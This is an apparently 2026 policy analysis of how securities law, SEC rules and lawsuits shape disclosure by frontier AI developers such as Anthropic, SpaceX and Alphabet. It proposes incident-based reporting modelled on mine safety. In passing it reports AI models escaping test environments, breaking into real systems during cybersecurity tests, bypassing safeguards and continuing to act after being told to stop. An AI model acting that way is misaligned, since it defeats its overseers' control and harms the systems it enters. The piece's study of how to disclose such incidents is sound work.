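Shareholders may have trouble proving what directors knew. In cases like Boeing's, they use their right to inspect company records before suing. Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025, generally to formal documents such as minutes and board presentations. Shareholders might now be unable to get an email in which an engineer warned that a model was out of control, unless someone had passed it on to the board.

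### Arbitration and limits on suits

For decades, SEC staff discouraged companies from making shareholders take securities claims to private arbitration. The investment firm Carlyle dropped such a clause from its 2012 offering after the staff objected. In September 2025 the SEC changed its policy and said an arbitration clause would not affect whether it lets a registration take effect.

SpaceX, which is incorporated in Texas, has used this freedom. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* describes an untested system that sends shareholders' disputes to the Texas Business Court and to arbitration, and bars class actions, in which many investors sue together. An investor who lost $1,000 from a false statement about Grok would rarely pay a lawyer to pursue the claim alone, but a million such investors in a class action would have a claim worth $1 billion. Lawyers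 told Law360 that someone would certainly challenge the system in court, and that if the system survived, SpaceX could face an unmanageable number of separate arbitrations.

Arbitration also usually takes place in private and creates no precedent. If Alphabet and Facebook had been able to send their cases to arbitration, other companies would have had no rulings on how to describe a risk that had already occurred. The SEC and state attorneys general can still go to court because they did not agree to SpaceX's terms.

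A 2025 change to Delaware law appears to stop companies from forcing federal securities claims into arbitration, so Anthropic and OpenAI probably could not copy SpaceX's arbitration system without reincorporating in another state.

Since May 2025, Texas has also protected directors by letting listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before they bring a derivative suit. At SpaceX, a 3% requirement would mean owning roughly $43 billion of shares, the same as under its rule on shareholder proposals, so almost nobody could bring a case like the Boeing one. In Delaware, a shareholder with a single share can generally bring a derivative suit, except for claims about how a public benefit corporation balances its interests.

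### Would fewer lawsuits make companies franker?

Supporters of these limits argue that companies write vaguely because investors can use specific statements against them. Some evidence supports this. The accounting researchers Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that high-technology companies published more forecasts after Congress gave forward-looking statements a safe harbor in 1995, and that the forecasts did not become less accurate. Lawyers' advice after the Alphabet ruling also supports the argument. Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures* suggested that companies add a notice saying that the events they warn about may already have happened, which gives investors no new facts.

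SpaceX put a similar notice at the start of its risk factors. It may not offer much protection, since McKeown held that broad cautions did not shield Facebook when it failed to acknowledge a danger it knew about. On that reasoning, a company that knows of a serious incident is safest describing it. Anthropic did so in its prospectus, and Alphabet did so more briefly in its October report. Both chose the kind of wording that the Ninth Circuit's rulings encourage, though not necessarily because of those rulings.

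SpaceX has gone furthest to limit lawsuits, but its ban on class actions gives it no additional reason to be frank with investors. The ban protects the company equally whether it describes an incident honestly, presents it as a mere possibility, or lies about it. The 1995 safe harbor at least rewards companies that add meaningful warnings to their forecasts. SpaceX also told investors less than Anthropic did about the control of its models, but this is weak evidence against its approach, because Anthropic sells itself on safety and SpaceX does not.

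## Should listed AI companies have to disclose more?

Lawsuits can punish a company for what it told investors, but only lawmakers or the SEC can require it to disclose more. In 2026, however, the SEC proposed letting companies report less often and in less detail, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, has argued against new disclosure rules for AI.

### The advisory committee's recommendation

The main formal proposal for more disclosure came from the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to give the agency investors' views. The committee adopted it by 14 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*. As Crowell's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, a company would have to:

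- define what it means by "artificial intelligence"
- say whether its board, or a committee of the board, oversees the use of AI
- describe, where material, how it uses AI and how this affects its operations and its consumers.

The committee's main complaint was that companies' AI disclosures were inconsistent. It cited figures showing that 60% of S&P 500 companies saw AI as a material risk, but only 40% made AI-related disclosures and 15% disclosed anything about board oversight of AI. It wanted the SEC to add guidance to existing items of Regulation S-K rather than write a new item.

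Atkins rejected the idea shortly before the vote. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), he said the SEC should not write a detailed requirement for every "new thing" that affects a business, because companies already must disclose AI's material effects. He made the same argument in March, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026). The SEC does not have to follow the committee's advice, and Crowell thought it unlikely to, partly because the commission was about to lose its last Democratic member.

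The recommendation would add little to what frontier developers disclose, because the committee was thinking mostly of companies that use AI, such as an airline that sets fares with it. The part about board oversight would help, since SpaceX's prospectus summary and risk factors name nobody responsible for AI safety. But a developer would not have to disclose how it divides its compute, what it spends on safety or how often it has lost control of a model.

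### What the SEC wants to cut

In January 2026 the SEC announced a review of all of Regulation S-K. Atkins argued that the rules produce so much immaterial information that it can hide what matters, according to DLA Piper's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K*. Several of the SEC's proposals since then would affect frontier developers:

- **Half-yearly reports (May 5).** Companies could replace the quarterly 10-Q with a new Form 10-S. It would require the same types of disclosure but cover six months, as Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer (2026), in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, explain.
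- **Lighter rules for smaller and newer companies (May 19).** About 81% of listed companies could disclose less and would not need an auditor's report on their internal controls. Newly listed companies would get a five-year "on-ramp", according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Transformative Reforms to Help Public Companies Conduct Registered Offerings* (2026).
- **No federal right to put proposals on the ballot (September 16).** The SEC would abolish Rule 14a-8, which shareholders have used to request votes on AI. No state requires companies to publish such proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.
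- **Less detail on executives' pay (November 13).** Most companies would report the pay of two executives instead of five or more, and could leave out perks worth less than $150,000 in total, up from $10,000 (as the SEC (2026) announced).

If the final rule sets no limit on size, SpaceX and Anthropic could qualify for the on-ramp as newly listed companies, even though they are among the most valuable companies in the world. Under current rules, SpaceX's auditor must report on the company's internal controls in early 2028. With the on-ramp, it might not have to do so until several years later.

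Half-yearly reporting would delay disclosures about compute. SpaceX's third-quarter report showed investors how fast its AI spending and revenue were growing. Under the proposed timetable, the company could have waited until early 2027 to disclose this.

Many investors have objected. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), from the Keep It Quarterly campaign, counts more than 200,000 comments to the SEC, 99% of them against half-yearly reports. Campaigns can generate letters in bulk, so the count is a weak guide to what investors in general think. But Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that professional bodies are also opposed, including the CFA Institute, which represents investment analysts. Cohn (2026), in *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll*, describes a survey in which most investors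 preferred quarterly reports.

Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warned that letting companies choose whether to report quarterly or every six months could make reporting less standardized. An analyst might have three months of results from one AI developer and six from another. The rule was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton published *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), which included criticism from a group of accounting professors.

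### Proposals aimed at AI developers

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed AI-specific proposal. It recommends that the SEC define "material AI incidents" and add AI risks to existing filings, following the approach of the agency's 2023 rule on cyberattacks. The paper's examples include systematic model failures, major service outages and the loss of access to another company's model. These are mostly commercial failures. A model's escape from a test environment might not qualify if it didn't interrupt service, so a rule meant to cover loss of control would have to include it explicitly.

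Others think the SEC already has most of the rules it needs. WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) argued that SEC staff should use their comments on draft prospectuses to work out what is material for AI companies. This is quick and needs no vote. Staff have already asked SpaceX about its compute contract with Anthropic. But a comment binds only the company that receives it, and the public sees it only after the registration clears. A later WJLTA article, *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, noted that the SEC still had no guidance specific to the sector.

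Members of Congress have asked AI companies for information directly. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Anthropic about its finances and safety on October 27, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant* (2026). She asked how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it, which would show how far it depends on circular deals. On the same day, three House Democrats asked Anthropic and four other companies for a list of incidents in which models had escaped control or bypassed safeguards, according to DoNews (2026). They also asked to be told of new incidents within 48 hours, or 24 if critical infrastructure was involved. Neither letter created a legal duty to disclose.

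In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) objected that nearly $900 billion of commitments appeared in footnotes and that the 2026 results had not been formally audited. The SEC can block a registration that is false or incomplete, but not because it thinks the business is too risky. Anthropic had disclosed the commitments, so Scherer's complaint about them is more an argument for making such totals prominent than for blocking the offering.

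### What mandatory disclosure would add

Required figures would be more useful than voluntary ones partly because an auditor might check them, but how closely would depend on where the figures appear. Auditors examine the annual accounts and the notes to them, but read management's discussion and the risk factors only for obvious conflicts with the accounts. If a developer had to report the split between training and inference in the notes, its auditor would test how it had divided the cost of shared chips. The same split would get much less scrutiny in management's discussion. The SEC usually leaves the content of the notes to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that sets US accounting standards, so a rule requiring compute figures in the notes might have to come from the board.

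An auditor could check a safety budget in the same way, once the company had defined it, and could count the incidents in a log. But auditors have no accepted method for judging whether a model is safe. A rule that required an audited statement of "AI risk" would therefore call for assurance that no one can provide at present.

Requiring more disclosure would also increase legal liability for false claims. Investors can sue a company and its directors under Section 11 over a false figure in a prospectus, while many false claims in blog posts go unpunished. The benefit is limited because investors have to show a financial loss, and arbitration clauses like SpaceX's could keep many of them out of court.

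The case for requiring comparable figures is stronger. MiniMax reports the cost of training, Anthropic estimates how its compute divides between research and customers, and SpaceX reports neither. Investors therefore cannot compare the three, though each company presumably tracks its chip use closely. But a common definition of training compute would be partly arbitrary, and SEC commissioner Hester Peirce has questioned whether AI disclosures should "force conformity" on companies that use the technology differently.

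The SEC already accepts some arbitrariness in other industries' disclosures. Oil companies must report estimates of their proved reserves, using a common definition and an average of the past year's prices. The result is seldom the best forecast of what a company will earn from its oil, but it lets investors compare companies. An AI rule would also cost little to apply, because only a handful of listed companies train frontier models and at least one already produces a similar split.

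Disclosure would also help policymakers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that frontier AI rules could apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a certain amount. Officials could not easily apply such a rule to Google DeepMind, whose costs are spread across several parts of Alphabet's accounts. OpenAI's accounts are public only through leaks. If companies had to disclose their compute spending, officials could see which ones exceeded the threshold without first investigating them.

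Other facts would be more useful to governments before training starts than in an annual report afterward. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists the expected dates of a training run, the computing operations it will use and a description of its data. It considers which of these a company should publish and which it should give only to trusted parties such as its home government. Securities filings are always public, so they suit only the information a company should publish.

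### Investors' losses and everyone else's

The materiality test measures a danger by its effect on investors, which can be a small part of the total harm. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) made this objection when Anthropic listed. The law required the company to warn the people buying its shares, but everyone else faces the same danger without receiving any of the profits.

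Suppose a frontier developer is worth $1.5 trillion and there is a 1% chance that one of its models causes $20 trillion of damage. If that happened, the company would pay victims everything it had and become worthless. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so everyone else would bear the other $18.5 trillion.

| | Shareholders | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $1.5 trillion | $18.5 trillion | $20 trillion |
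| Expected loss at a 1% chance | $15 billion | $185 billion | $200 billion |
| Net effect of a $30 billion safeguard that removes the risk | –$15 billion | +$185 billion | +$170 billion |

The safeguard is an excellent investment for society but a bad one for shareholders, who would pay $30 billion to avoid an expected loss of $15 billion. Investors who cared only about this company's value would vote against it even if they were perfectly informed, so more disclosure would not change their votes.

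The share price would also be a poor warning of rising risk, because a doubling of the chance of disaster could go unnoticed among ordinary market movements. If the company announced that this chance had doubled to 2%, its value should fall by another $15 billion, or 1%. Anthropic's shares fell by more than 8% on their second day of trading, with no such announcement.

Many shareholders own shares in more than one company. An index fund that holds most of the market would lose money if an AI accident damaged its other investments, so it has a reason to support the safeguard. But the value of its portfolio does not reflect most harm to people's lives, and the largest index fund managers have recently supported very few proposals on social questions.

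Congress can avoid this problem by requiring companies to disclose certain facts whether or not they are material to investors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 contains several such requirements. Two of them, on mine safety and conflict minerals, had very different results.

### Mine safety and conflict minerals

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Dodd-Frank then required listed mine owners to put their safety records in their quarterly and annual reports, and to file an 8-K within four business days if a federal inspector issued an imminent-danger order. The safety records were already on a government website, so the law mainly changed where people saw them.

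That let researchers measure the effect of the filing itself. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not, before and after the law. Both groups faced the same safety rules and had their records on the same website, so if safety improved more in the first group, the new filings were a likely cause.

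Relative to the other mines, citations for safety violations at the affected mines fell by about 11% and injuries fell by about 13%. Productivity per worker also fell, which suggests that owners gave up some output for safety. Share prices and the holdings of investment funds reacted more to safety problems after the law took effect, so greater attention from investors probably explains part of the change. The study would overstate the effect if inspectors or the press had also begun to treat listed owners differently after the explosion.

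This is the best evidence that a securities filing can reduce physical harm, even when it contains nothing new. But the mine owners were reporting violations that federal inspectors had already recorded under published rules. Inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year, and no federal inspector does the same for AI models. If each developer decided for itself what counted as an incident, the one that looked hardest for problems would report the most and appear the least safe.

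An AI rule could come closer to the mining model by basing disclosure on events that leave a record outside the company, such as an unauthorized entry into another organization's computers, or on the findings of outside evaluators. California and New York will collect reports of some serious incidents but keep much of the information confidential.

Dodd-Frank's conflict-minerals rule covered tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, whose sale had helped finance armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Manufacturers had to check whether the metals in their products came from Congo or its neighbors and describe how they checked. The SEC expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion on compliance at first. In the first year's filings, about two-thirds of companies could not determine where their minerals came from, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews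 federal programs for Congress. In 2024 the GAO reported no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo.

A federal appeals court also struck down part of the rule, which required companies to say in some cases that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court held in 2014, and again in 2015, that this requirement violated the companies' freedom of speech. The rest of the rule remains in force, but in 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the most demanding checks.

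The two rules differ mostly in how much control companies have over what they must report on. A mine owner can make its own mine safer, while an electronics company may be many suppliers away from the mine that produced its tin. Frontier developers are more like mine owners, because they run their own training and testing and can read their own logs. The court's ruling also suggests that an AI rule would be legally safer if it asked for facts, such as the number of incidents, and did not make a company describe its own models as dangerous.

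### The climate rule

The SEC's climate rule shows what can happen when the agency acts without a specific instruction from Congress. In March 2024 it voted three to two to require companies to report climate risks, and larger ones to report some greenhouse gas emissions if these were material. Opponents sued at once, and the SEC suspended the rule before it took effect. In March 2025, under new leadership, the agency stopped defending the rule in court.

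The SEC has since proposed to withdraw it altogether in *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), which invited comments until August 3. A group of state financial officers supported the withdrawal, which could save companies more than $7.9 billion, according to West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*. Chemnick's *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (2026) reports that public pension fund managers opposed the withdrawal because the information is often unavailable elsewhere. Investor advocates also doubt that the reversal is legal, and Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* says another court case is likely.

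A rule on AI safety that passed by a similar vote would probably face the same challenge, that the SEC was using investor protection to make policy on something else. Atkins has already accused politicians, interest groups and sometimes the SEC itself of having "weaponized the disclosure regime" for social and political ends, in a speech excerpted in PLI's *Chairman Atkins’ Speech*. In *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda for Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, Uyeda (2025) similarly argued that Congress left corporate governance to the states, so the SEC should not use disclosure to impose its own preferences on boards.

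Uyeda's argument has some force against a rule that would embarrass companies into creating an AI safety committee. It is weaker against the advisory committee's version, which would let a company answer that its board does not oversee AI. Still, a rule on incidents or safety spending would last longer if Congress wrote it. The mine-safety and conflict-minerals rules have survived several changes of leadership at the SEC because the agency cannot repeal the statutes that require them.

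### Whether anyone learns from risk factors

Critics of disclosure often say that new requirements produce more boilerplate. Atkins agrees that risk factors have become too long and defensive. He and Jim Moloney, who directs the SEC division that reviews filings, have suggested a standard list of common risks or some protection from lawsuits, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*. A standard list could help readers find what Anthropic says about its models in more than 90 pages of warnings. But it would do harm if it included loss of control, because developers could then cover that risk by reference and say nothing about their own record.

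Research suggests that risk factors are more informative than their reputation implies. Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that investors took the information into account. But Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, found that the market's reaction weakened after the 2008 financial crisis, when companies had more reason to list every danger for legal protection.

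Specific warnings appear to be more useful than general ones. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu measured how often companies used names, places, dates and numbers in their risk factors. Share prices reacted more strongly to filings with more of these details, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risks. By that standard, Anthropic's statement that four of its models had broken into real systems is useful, while SpaceX's assurance that it devotes "significant resources" to testing is almost useless.

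Changes in the wording of companies' reports also carry information that many investors miss. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared companies' reports from 1995 to 2014 with their earlier ones. Companies that rewrote their reports tended to do worse later. An investor who bet against them and bought companies whose reports changed little would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than the usual measures of risk could explain. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, so most investors presumably did not compare the texts. The SEC could help them cheaply by requiring companies to mark what they had changed.

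Company warnings about AI have become more common but not much more precise. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch, Spanakis and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many companies gave only generic warnings or did not explain how they were addressing the risks. Most of these companies use AI rather than build it, so the results are only a rough guide to frontier developers.

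Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It’s a Market in Need of Disclosure* says listed companies "disclose only platitudes" about AI. That still fairly describes much of what Alphabet and SpaceX have written about testing, but it fits Anthropic's prospectus less well. The evidence as a whole supports asking developers to report a few numbers and what has changed since their last report. A rule that only asked for more discussion of AI risk would probably make filings longer without making them more informative.

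### Rivals, attackers and the cyber rule

Developers also argue that disclosing details would help competitors and criminals. The risk depends on what is disclosed. A yearly total for training compute gives a rival little help in building a better model, and MiniMax has published one. The cost and timing of a single training run would reveal more. A description of how a model got past its safeguards could help others do the same.

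The SEC faced the same problem when it wrote its 2023 rule on cyberattacks. A company must describe an attack's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. But it may leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and the US attorney general can delay a report that would endanger national security or public safety. An AI rule could copy both exceptions.

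In November 2023, a month before companies had to comply with the cyber rule, a criminal group that had stolen data from MeridianLink, a software company, complained to the SEC that its victim had not reported the theft. Once the rule applied, many companies reported attacks that they had not found to be material, apparently to be safe. In May 2024 the head of the SEC division that reviews filings asked them to put such reports under a different heading, so that investors could tell which attacks were serious. Banking groups asked the SEC in 2025 to repeal the four-day requirement, partly because attackers could use it to pressure victims. Uyeda has separately suggested simplifying the annual description of cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

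For AI, the greater weakness is that the reporting deadline starts to run only when a company decides that an incident is material. Anthropic's four break-ins during cybersecurity tests did little obvious damage to its business, so such a rule might not have led to any 8-K filings. The mining rule avoids this problem by naming the event that must be reported. A company must report any imminent-danger order, even if it is so large that closing one mine would hardly affect its profits.

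A named event might be a model gaining unauthorized access to an outside system, or continuing to act after being told to stop. Such a rule would cover some trivial cases, and companies would argue about the definition. But the public would no longer depend on a company's judgment of what matters to its share price.

### Lawyers and candor

Including safety reports in securities filings could make the reports worse. Anthropic's August risk report contains judgments such as "somewhat likely", which outside reviewers at METR could dispute. If that report had been part of the prospectus, it would have been subject to Section 11 liability, and lawyers would have had good reason to remove those judgments.

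One way to reduce this danger is to let companies "furnish" information instead of "filing" it, as the SEC already does for some disclosures, such as press releases on quarterly results. Furnished information does not automatically become part of a prospectus, so Section 11 normally does not apply, although deliberate or reckless falsehoods are still illegal. Congress or the SEC could require a developer to furnish its existing risk report and to file only simple facts, such as its spending on safety compute and the number of serious incidents, because lawyers have less room to make numbers vague than prose.

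Investors would lose some protection under this arrangement, because a careless error in a furnished risk report would be harder to punish than the same error in a prospectus. That seems a reasonable trade for keeping reports that outsiders can criticize, since the likely alternative is a filed report that contains very little information.

### Quarterly pressure

Some people support half-yearly reporting because they think frequent reporting makes managers shortsighted. At an AI developer, executives could release a model too early to meet a quarterly target. For example, delaying a September 20 release by three weeks for more testing would keep the model from adding to third-quarter revenue.

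There is evidence of such pressure. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, surveyed about 400 financial executives and found that 80% would cut spending on things such as research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. Safety testing that brings in no revenue could be easy to cut. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), by Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, found that American companies invested less after they began to report more often between 1950 and 1970.

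More recent evidence from Britain differs. Britain required quarterly updates from 2007 to 2014. *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal, 2017) found that neither introducing nor dropping the requirement had a clear effect on investment. Fewer than 10% of the companies had stopped quarterly reporting by the end of 2015, which suggests that many investors wanted the updates.

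Even before they had to file quarterly reports, AI developers were under pressure to release models quickly. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for listings within the same two weeks in June. Competition and the need to raise money seem to explain this better than reporting deadlines do. Quarterly reports may add to the pressure, but switching to six-monthly reports would leave most of it in place and give investors fewer chances to notice its effects. It would be better for companies to tell investors when they delay a model for safety reasons, so that investors don't mistake the delay for a sign that the product has failed.

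### Staying private

Requiring listed companies to disclose more would give AI developers more reason to avoid listing. OpenAI can already raise very large sums privately, and it would have another reason to delay listing if listed companies had to report every loss of control. A rule that applied only to listed developers could therefore leave the public knowing less about those that stayed private.

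The SEC has chosen to respond by cutting the rules for all listed companies. But disclosure is only part of the reason companies stay private. Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa found in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (2020) that a 1996 law contributed to the fall in listings by making it easier to raise large sums from private investors. This suggests that lighter rules for listed companies would only partly reverse the fall, and investors would lose information about companies that would have listed anyway.

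Moini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, proposes basing disclosure requirements on a developer's size instead of whether its shares are listed. Congress did something similar in 1964, when it extended the main reporting rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, estimated that the most affected companies' shares gained 11.5% to 22.1% relative to those of comparable listed companies between when the law was proposed and when it took effect. Investors apparently thought the information was worth more than it cost to produce.

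Unlike shares in those companies, shares in private AI developers change hands rarely and mostly among wealthy investors, who can demand information for themselves. The case for a size rule therefore depends more on the public's interest than on these investors' interests. California already requires safety reports from large developers, whether or not they are listed. A similar federal rule for compute and serious incidents would cover OpenAI now, so it could no longer avoid those disclosures by postponing its listing.
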